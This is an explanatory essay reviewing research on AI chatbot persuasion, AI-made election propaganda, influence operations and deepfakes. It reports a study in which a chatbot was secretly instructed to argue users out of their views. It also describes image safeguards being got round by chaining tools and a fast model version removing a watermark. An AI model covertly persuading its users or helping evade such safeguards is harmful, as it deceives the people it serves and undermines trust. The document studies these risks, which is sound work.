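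Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in opinion was on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that people who knew little about politics were the easiest to persuade. This suggests that chatbots have most influence where people haven't yet formed a firm view. If so, they could be more dangerous in a new emergency such as an epidemic, when people don't yet have settled opinions about the virus or quarantine.

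These results don't contradict Kalla and Broockman. The American experiment took place two months before the election, and News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that only a third of the effect remained after a month. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how they would have reacted in an ordinary campaign.

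AI can also out-persuade professionals, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters based on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

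AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also very bad at spotting its mistakes. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether people felt it had lied or made things up.

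After a conversation about Save the Children, people could also donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If it had shrunk by 60% every month, as the effect did in the first month of the 2025 study, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part persists.

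### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these studies recruited people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, which had web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

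After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot.
- The other 632 also used an unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

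The researchers chose basic income because covert persuasion had a good chance of working on that topic. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The researchers gave the chatbot secret instructions to argue its side in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation and only when the subject fitted.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is very small, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimated that the covert campaign would shift a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would shift it by 21. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of almost three points, so the true effect could be zero.

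Many people never encountered the covert arguments, even though the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had brought up basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%.

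### Why the two results differ tenfold

The rarity of the intended argument explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering that argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people who encountered the argument because of the experiment. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

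Forgetting seems to explain another part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have read about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the effect of encountering it was about 0.14. The researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

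The rest probably comes from how brief and subtle the arguments were. The sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it few, but their opinions didn't shift any further.

If these estimates are roughly right, a weaker message reduces the effect from 0.36 to 0.14, forgetting then reduces it to 0.068, and lack of exposure finally reduces it to 0.034. Each step cuts the effect by a factor of two to three, and together they account for the tenfold difference.

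A smaller test supports this explanation. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar covert instructions to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later. Covert instructions can therefore work reasonably well when the subject is certain to come up.

A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even in this experiment, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though their trust in it didn't fall measurably.

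### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment tested one little-discussed issue, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on subjects where people already have strong loyalties. They also tested only one style of covert instruction, on models without extra training for persuasion. A determined government or company could use that training, and the results from 2025 suggest it would make the models more persuasive.

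Velez's team also changed only the arguments that the chatbot added, not which facts or sources it showed when people asked ordinary questions. A chatbot's owner could change those even in conversations that aren't about politics. Someone who asks whether a fever is dangerous, for example, could get an answer that leaves out the health ministry's advice. The user might have no reason to suspect persuasion because nothing in the answer would look like an argument.

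The experiment couldn't measure what happens when the people around a user are also changing their minds. In a real campaign, a persuaded person might convince friends, or friends who used other chatbots might argue them out of their new view. Politicians and newspapers would also respond to any visible shift in opinion. These effects could make the total shift larger or smaller than the sum of the individual changes.

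Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which some researchers expect trust to erode. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. But the team can't say how long it lasted, because they cancelled a planned follow-up survey when the initial effect was so small.

These experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, voting intentions and small donations. They didn't test the outcomes that matter for catastrophe, such as whether people would stop believing an honest health ministry or ignore a quarantine. Persuading people to distrust doctors might be harder than persuading them about basic income, because they have personal experience of doctors. It might also be easier, because fear makes people receptive to rumours.

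### From one conversation to a whole population

The effect of a persuasion campaign on average opinion is roughly

population effect = share of people reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

The share of people who engage with a political chatbot can be very small. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advert, 73 or fewer (at most about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

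Suppose a campaign shows this advert to everyone. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, average opinion moves by 0.009 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.036 points on the 100-point scale. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Case | Share reached | Effect per conversation | Share that lasts | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert for a chatbot | 0.9% | 10 points | 40% | 0.036 points |
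| The chatbot is twice as persuasive | 0.9% | 20 points | 40% | 0.072 points |
| A popular chatbot raises the issue with one person in five | 20% | 10 points | 40% | 0.8 points |
| The same, about ten months later | 20% | 10 points | 14% | 0.28 points |
| Half the population, and twice as persuasive | 50% | 20 points | 40% | 4 points |

Doubling the reach has the same effect as doubling the persuasiveness, but reach has far more room to grow. Reaching everyone instead of 0.9% of the population would multiply the overall effect by about 110. If average agreement starts at 50, persuasiveness could increase at most fivefold, from the 10-point shift assumed here to the 50-point shift of converting everyone reached.

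The formula doesn't account for repeated conversations. If someone has the same conversation every month, each one adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next, the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. That is probably too high, since people would get bored or run out of new arguments to hear.

It also leaves out opponents. If two parties use equally good chatbots and reach equal numbers of people, their effects on average opinion roughly cancel out. People might still end up with more false beliefs, because both chatbots would make inaccurate claims.

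Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video adverts. This comparison is too favourable to AI. They assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in their surveys, but that video adverts would have only 1% of their survey effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, video adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

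Their experiments also show why forced attention matters. A three-minute video of a teacher moved support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, the same as a chatbot did, and both effects fell to about 5 points after five weeks. Newer models do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven advanced models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. But a human video can also have a large effect on people who have to watch it, so a large effect in a survey is weak evidence that AI could transform public opinion outside surveys.

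### Will future models persuade far better?

These experiments may understate the danger. AI is already more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation, but the experiments test only the models available at the time, and developers are finding better training methods. Future chatbots will also have more information about their users, and an AI companion that someone has trusted for years might influence them more than any unfamiliar chatbot in a survey could.

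The evidence so far suggests that AI's ability to persuade is improving steadily, with no sudden jump. In the 2025 study, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the most advanced models of the time would have moved people only about 3 points further. The best unmodified commercial model in that study moved people by 11.8 points, and the AI in the first two experiments of the 2026 study moved them by 13.9. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and control groups.

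More facts also bring diminishing returns. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI down in 2026, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by about 4 points. In their data, each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount of persuasion. If this pattern continued, adding 4 points to the original effect would take about 115 claims, or one every seven seconds in a 14-minute conversation, which is more than most people could take in. AI might find a completely different way to persuade people, but there is no sign of one in the experiments yet.

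Attention is therefore the more important limit. David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 studies, says it is hard to get people to engage with a persuasive chatbot at all. Velez's team cite figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, even though midterm elections were approaching.

But this understates how common political conversations are. About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss such subjects about 30 times a year. Politically engaged people probably account for a large share of these conversations, and they tend to have the firmest opinions. Even so, reach will be less of a limit if people start to use chatbots as their main source of news and advice. A chatbot with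 hundreds of millions of users can already reach them without adverts.

Warnings provide some protection against AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a short general warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

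Such warnings can also stop people from learning. DiGiuseppe and Robison used ChatGPT to try to talk 2,144 people out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% abandoned their belief completely. With the strongest warning, only 22% did, and people also trusted AI less as a source of reliable information.

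## What has AI-made propaganda done to elections so far?

Elections are the largest test so far of whether AI propaganda works outside experiments. Nearly half the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots and image generators were cheap and easy to use. Candidates, parties and foreign governments had reasons to use them for propaganda.

### The predictions for 2024

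Many people expected AI to do great harm to elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. PolitiFact reports that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that experts warned of deepfakes showing candidates saying things they never said.

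Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects didn't happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more. According to VICE, the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections.

People did use AI in these elections. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, cite an estimate that AI made about 12% of the images in posts on X about the US presidential election. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the country's longtime dictator, endorsing its candidates. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, soon won the presidency. The video probably deceived few people, since a party official posted it openly and Suharto had died in 2008. It may have appealed to nostalgia, but nobody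 can separate its effect from that of the family connection and the rest of the campaign.

### Why more and better fakes may change little

The simplest prediction was that AI would flood voters with false stories. Simon and Altay argue that this would matter only if AI produced more false material than reliable material, people saw it, and it persuaded them. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and consider the second the main obstacle, because people have limited attention and most get their news from a few familiar sources.

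People who read a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out. For example, people who dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that criticise vaccines. Suppose one of them reads ten false articles a week and already has 10,000 to choose from. If AI adds another 90,000, that person still reads about ten. Extra supply has an effect only if people wanted more misinformation than they could already find, and Simon and Altay see no sign of that.

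People also predicted that AI would make fakes more convincing. Simon and Altay agree that it can, and that liars gain more from this than newspapers do, because newspapers have reputations to lose. But propagandists already did well with old photographs under false captions, slowed-down videos and plain lies, which are good enough for an audience that wants the story to be true. The source also matters more than picture quality. A blurry phone video shown by the BBC will have far more influence than a polished one from an unknown account, and AI can't easily give the unknown account a reputation.

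This argument is weaker when people receive a fake from someone they trust. During India's 2024 election, a trader in Jaipur told NPR that friends had forwarded him AI-made memes. A clip gains some credibility when a friend sends it, even if its maker has none, although friends forwarded crude fakes long before AI.

The third prediction was that AI would write a different message for every voter. The chatbot experiments suggest that using personal information makes chatbots only slightly more persuasive, and Simon and Altay also describe practical obstacles. Parties need accurate, recent data about each voter, and they still have to pay to reach that voter. Many people dislike adverts that seem too closely tailored to them. Campaigns also leave much of the existing technology unused. Audits of Facebook adverts from 2020 found that official US campaigns used the most precise targeting mainly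 for highly negative messages.

Simon and Altay support their case with two very large experiments on ordinary political adverts. In one, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. In the other, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. If hundreds of adverts barely affect a voter, it shouldn't matter much that AI makes additional ones cheaper.

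### What the evidence could have missed

The lack of visible effects in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers often can't tell who saw what. Suppose AI propaganda reaches 5% of voters and persuades 2% of those to switch sides. One voter in 1,000 then switches, which changes the winning margin by 0.2 percentage points and could decide a very close election.

If researchers could choose at random who saw the propaganda, they could detect this effect by comparing about 5,000 people who saw it with 5,000 who didn't. If they could only compare a region that the propagandists targeted with one they ignored, they would need about 2 million voters in each, and the regions would have to be alike in every other way. Platforms have some of the data needed for the easier comparison, but outsiders rarely see it, and they see even less of the private messages between friends.

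The 2024 evidence therefore counts against large effects but can't rule out small ones, so AI could have changed the winner of a close race somewhere. The evidence is more informative about the coordination claim, which requires AI to weaken a whole country's ability to make decisions. Countries regularly cope with close elections, so a small effect that changed the result of one probably wouldn't do that.

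AI could also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Michigan Public quotes one observer who thought there had been "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people began to give up. Simon and Altay doubt that such pollution does much damage while people can still turn to a few sources they know. They add that alarm about AI could lower trust in democracy. If they are right, a voter who repeatedly hears that deepfakes are deciding elections may lose confidence in the results even if no deepfake has changed a vote.

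Elections may also be unusually resistant to propaganda. Voters have months to prepare, most already prefer a party, and any new message competes with thousands of others. Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could have more influence where little other information is available. The first days of an epidemic with an unknown virus would be such a situation, so weak effects in elections are only limited evidence about how propaganda would work in emergencies.

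The tools have also improved since 2024. Simon and Altay expect their argument to hold anyway, because people's attention is limited however good the fakes are. That is reasonable for videos, but the argument would fail if AI became good at finding an audience as well as making content.

### The 2026 midterms

AI advertising grew greatly in the next American election cycle, the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that it had found 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the project's October count and its figure for 2024. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026)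 reported a higher spending total, crediting the journalism institute Poynter.

| When | AI adverts found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million |

The Wesleyan team looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff watch for signs of AI. Closer attention could therefore explain some of the growth, but it can't plausibly explain an increase of more than 3,000-fold. The counts are probably too low, because AI is hard to spot and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Only 27% of the adverts in the October count had one.

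These figures fit Simon and Altay's argument about reach. The October count is about $620,000 per advert, which bought airtime and online placement. AI can make a video for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay for people to see it. Even $187 million is only about 1.2% of the $15 billion that Simon and Altay say was spent in the whole 2024 cycle.

Many of the adverts were closer to mockery than to forged evidence. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) mentions another showing Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

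Adverts like these might work even on people who know they are fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person anyway. This is plausible. Cartoonists and satirists have relied on the same effect for centuries, though the mockery now looks like news footage.

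It is hard to tell whether any of this changed votes. Campaigns spend most in close races, so places with many AI adverts also differ in other ways from places with few. AI adverts often replace conventional ones, too. If a group would otherwise have spent the same $620,000 on a conventional attack advert, AI's effect is only the difference between what the two adverts achieve. Conventional adverts achieve so little that the AI version would have to be several times more persuasive to make a noticeable difference.

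AI-made propaganda could even be less persuasive than conventional propaganda. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* refers to growing evidence that AI-made adverts can backfire, and notes that Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for his about Zohran Mamdani in New York's mayoral race. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But people who disapprove of an advert may still be influenced by it, so the survey is better evidence of the risk to a campaign's reputation than of the advert's persuasiveness.

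Gueorguieva and colleagues collected material from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025 and ran it through AI detectors. AI content increased over the period, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Challengers produced significantly more than incumbents, perhaps because they have fewer staff. The detectors make mistakes, and more AI content doesn't necessarily mean more deception, since much of it was presumably routine text about a candidate's policies.

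Overall, candidates in states that restrict AI content or require its disclosure didn't produce measurably less of it. But these laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, so an honest campaign biography written by a chatbot wouldn't break them. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the laws reduced deceptive content.

### What chatbots do with election lies

Voters now also get election information directly from AI. Xinhua reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. In a 2024 survey of several countries that Simon and Altay cite, just 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. The questions and populations differ, so the comparison is rough,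 but it suggests one of the limits on AI's reach is weakening. Voters see search summaries when they look something up, so no one has to pay to reach them.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what the chatbots answer. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), written by one of the researchers, describes the results. The team asked the chatbots questions containing false claims, such as that officials rig voting machines, and used the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers to write them.

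All six refused to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them, but they made smaller mistakes. When asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A voter who believed that whole answer would still have a more accurate view of elections than one who believed the conspiracy theory.

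The same companies' image tools did much worse. Every tool the team tested produced convincing fake images, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration event, and an official-looking memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these images were authentic, most answered incorrectly, in some cases about images they had made themselves. The chatbots still failed after a California law started requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and provide free detection tools.

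The safeguards that existed were often easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, drew a person tampering with mail but left out the ballots. The researchers then uploaded the image to Gemini, which added the ballots when asked. A fast version of ChatGPT removed a "fictional" watermark that a slower version had refused to remove.

When the team repeated some tests in October, ChatGPT had improved and drew only cartoons in response to requests about election fraud. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Companies can evidently fix these problems but also undo the fixes within months.

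The audit measured what the tools would make, but fakes do harm only if people see them. The failure to recognise fakes may be the more worrying result. If someone asks a chatbot whether a fake picture of ballot fraud is real and it says the picture looks real, they have been misled by the tool they used to check.

### How an influence operation finds an audience

An *influence operation* is a coordinated campaign to shape opinion while hiding who runs it. The operators first make content, such as articles, posts and images. They then set up accounts or invent people to publish it, each with a name, a face and a believable history. Finally, they have to reach an audience by attracting followers, buying adverts, getting platforms to recommend their posts or persuading a trusted outlet to repeat the story.

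AI has made propaganda very cheap to write, because a government no longer needs a large staff of writers fluent in the target's language. It has also made much of the work of running fake personas cheaper, since a chatbot can invent a biography and keep writing in the same voice. Operators may still need phone numbers, email addresses and accounts that the platform won't delete.

AI helps propagandists least with reaching readers, but it does help them get posts past a platform's moderators. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, told Xinhua that propagandists can keep slightly altering a post until some version gets through. This keeps the post online but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

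An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 got around this problem by placing stories in outlets that already had an audience. As Ahmed describes it, the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write news stories under their names. They tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

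This case weakens Simon and Altay's argument about sources. AI couldn't give the operators a good reputation, but it helped them use the reputations of real newspapers. Small outlets with few editors are probably the easiest to fool. But 100 stories worldwide is a small operation, OpenAI detected and stopped it, and the disclosure doesn't show that the stories changed anyone's opinion.

Schroeder and co-authors warned in *Science* in 2026 about a more ambitious method, using coordinated swarms of AI accounts to imitate public agreement. Operators can use it to change what people think everyone else believes, without making any false factual claims. Suppose 30 residents discuss a quarantine in a neighbourhood forum, and 20 of them support it. If an operator adds 30 fake residents who all oppose it, support appears to fall from two-thirds to one-third. Some real residents may then decide that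 obeying is pointless because they think their neighbours won't.

A swarm of AI accounts could partly overcome the problem of reach, because the forum already has readers. If platforms recommend posts that get many replies, the accounts could also push a post to a wider audience by replying to each other. Earlier operators could do this too, but only with people writing every reply or with crude bots that repeated themselves. These accounts can remember earlier conversations, disagree about small things and answer a suspicious neighbour.

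The warning is about what such swarms could do. The Iranian operation used seven invented people, far fewer than a swarm would need to imitate public opinion across a country. Neighbours might also notice 30 strangers, and platforms can demand proof of identity or delete accounts that behave alike.

The known cases include only the operations that somebody detected. OpenAI can watch for misuse of its own chatbots, but it can't see what propagandists do with freely available models on their own computers. A swarm of AI-run accounts that convincingly imitated ordinary residents would look like a change in public opinion, and researchers without access to the platforms' account data would have trouble telling the two apart.

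## Do fakes make people stop believing what is true?

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, because people who know that AI can imitate anyone may start to doubt real recordings. In the quarantine story, the health minister could broadcast a genuine appeal to stay at home, and many residents could dismiss it as another fake. The weak effects of AI propaganda on elections are only slight evidence against this worry, because general doubt could spread without any single fake changing a vote.

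### Recordings as a check on liars

The philosopher Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep people honest by exposing lies after the event. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, then had to release a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Recordings also discourage people from lying, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini thinks this deterrent matters more.

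She fears a series of public disputes about whether damaging recordings are real. After enough of them, anyone caught on tape could plausibly call the recording a deepfake, so public figures would have less reason to tell the truth. People would then trust a recording only as much as they trust the person who supplied it.

People have known about altered photographs for decades and still mostly believe each other, but Rini argues that losing faith in video would be a bigger shock because video feels more like reality than a still picture does. Someone who doubts a video can ask for a second recording of the same event, but a forger with good AI software could make that too. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini says that people could fall back on audio and video when Photoshop made photographs unreliable, and that she isn't sure there is anything left to fall back on now.

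Rini gives examples as evidence of the deterrent effect but doesn't measure it. She only suspects that people have lied less since cameras became common. If cameras never made politicians much more honest, losing them as a check would do less harm than she thinks.

### How much should a video change your mind?

People don't have time to verify everything, so they need some sources they can trust without much checking. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis describes video as the next best thing to being there. His paper *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. Roughly, a video carries information if seeing it should change how likely you think an event is.

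Suppose there are 1,000 rumours of politicians taking bribes, and 100 of them are true. Before you see any evidence, each rumour has a 10% chance of being true. Genuine videos exist for 50 of the true rumours, and forgers have made videos for 50 of the false ones. Half of all the videos are fake, so a rumour with a video has a 50% chance of being true. The video has multiplied the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1.

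The last column of the table covers a more surprising type of claim, of which only one in 1,000 is true. The assumed chances that a true claim has a genuine video and that a false claim has a fake one are the same as before.

| Share of the bribery videos that are fake | The video multiplies the odds by | Chance the claim is true, if it was 10% before | Chance the claim is true, if it was 0.1% before |
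|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 99% | 47% |
| 10% | 81 | 90% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 9 | 50% | 0.9% |

When half the videos are fake, a video is still useful evidence of an ordinary scandal but nearly worthless as evidence of something very unusual. This is a problem for disaster warnings, because a sensible person could dismiss the first video from a hospital full of patients with an unknown disease.

Viewers can judge videos by their source. If half the videos from anonymous accounts are fake but only one in 1,000 from a careful newspaper is, people who rely on the newspaper lose very little. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) argues that deepfakes may well produce more false alarms and still be a negligible threat to knowledge.

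### Trusting the people behind the camera

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that Rini misunderstands why people could trust recordings. He thinks press photographs are reliable because photographers, editors and publishers follow rules against faking and punish those who break them. People who use a thermometer similarly rely on those who designed and maintained it, even if they never think about them. Deepfakes make rule-breaking more common, but people have always broken the rules, so he thinks video becomes somewhat less reliable rather than completely unreliable.

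He supports this with the history of photography. In 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again, after a photographer sold pictures of customers with "spirits" beside them. In 1871 Eugène Appert combined photographs of posed actors with pasted heads and published the results as pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. American newspapers routinely touched up their pictures by hand.

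Reporters began to treat "faker" as an insult in the 1890s, and press photographers later built a professional identity around not faking. No new camera solved the problem of faked photographs. Habgood-Coote concludes that societies can repair trust in recordings by changing how people make, publish and check them.

This is a good reply to the claim that deepfakes will stop people from learning things from video, but it is less reassuring about the next twenty years. One New York paper was still printing staged and composite pictures in the 1920s, about three decades after reporters turned against faking. The professional rules also covered a limited number of newspapers, whereas a stranger who forwards a clip on WhatsApp has no editor and isn't risking a career. The rules worked because readers came to trust the press, which is harder to repeat where people already distrust it.

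Philosophers in this debate mostly ask what people are entitled to believe. *Real Fakes* notes that people's actual beliefs have more influence on what they do, and that only experiments can measure those beliefs.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more easily dismiss true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for this advantage in 2019.

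In August 2024, Donald Trump said that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd waiting for her plane. Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, report that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. Supporters of the claim pointed out that the plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away. Jackson and Conroy add that people usually dismiss real evidence as fake to escape blame, whereas Trump did so to deny that his opponent was popular.

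That lie was easy to check because so many people were there. A video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, was harder to check. It appeared in late 2018, after he had been out of sight for months following a stroke. Opponents called the video a deepfake, and some thought he was dead. Rini says the video was probably genuine and that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. A false claim of fakery can therefore help to destabilise a government, at least when its president has been missing for months.

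Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five experiments on 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response. In one version, the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading lies.

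When people had only read about the scandal, both responses raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who said nothing, while 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the story was fake. This claim also raised support more than an apology did, and at least as much as a plain denial. In another experiment, though, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

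The tactic mostly failed against video. Saying that nobody can tell what is true had no detectable effect in either video experiment. Blaming opponents had no detectable effect in the first but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in the second.

This pattern doesn't fit the theory very well. If deepfakes gave liars this power, the excuse should work best against video, and it should work by making people doubt the scandal. Schiff and colleagues found only mixed evidence that people doubted the scandal more. Some supporters may just have wanted a reason to stay loyal, and politicians could give them one long before AI. The false claims also generally didn't reduce trust in the media.

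These experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so the result for video may be out of date. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test, run in early 2024. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of an American state politician slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who read the apology.

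Much of this apparently large gap could come from the damage done by apologising, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The study's analysis supports this reading, since only about a sixth of the gap was due to people thinking the video was fake. Trust in the media didn't fall in this experiment either.

More worryingly, people were unsure on average whether a real video of one of the two politicians had been technically manipulated, even when they had just read the politician's apology admitting what it showed. Their average rating was 4.1, where 4 meant undecided. The question itself may have made them suspicious, since it came with a definition of deepfakes.

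Each politician who falsely dismisses a real video as fake makes true denials a little less convincing, so honest officials face the reverse of the liar's dividend. In the quarantine story, the ministry truthfully says that the video of the minister is fake, but a guilty ministry would say the same. The experiments tested only false denials, so they don't measure how much credibility honest officials lose.

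### What warnings do to trust in news

The best evidence on general doubt comes from a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave a short quiz to 17,199 of the newspaper's readers in February and March 2025. Half looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to say which ones AI had made. The other half looked at similar pictures, all real, and guessed which countries they came from.

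Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms, including the newspaper that set the quiz, fell by only about 0.05. The abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* gives a fall of 0.1, which is also small.

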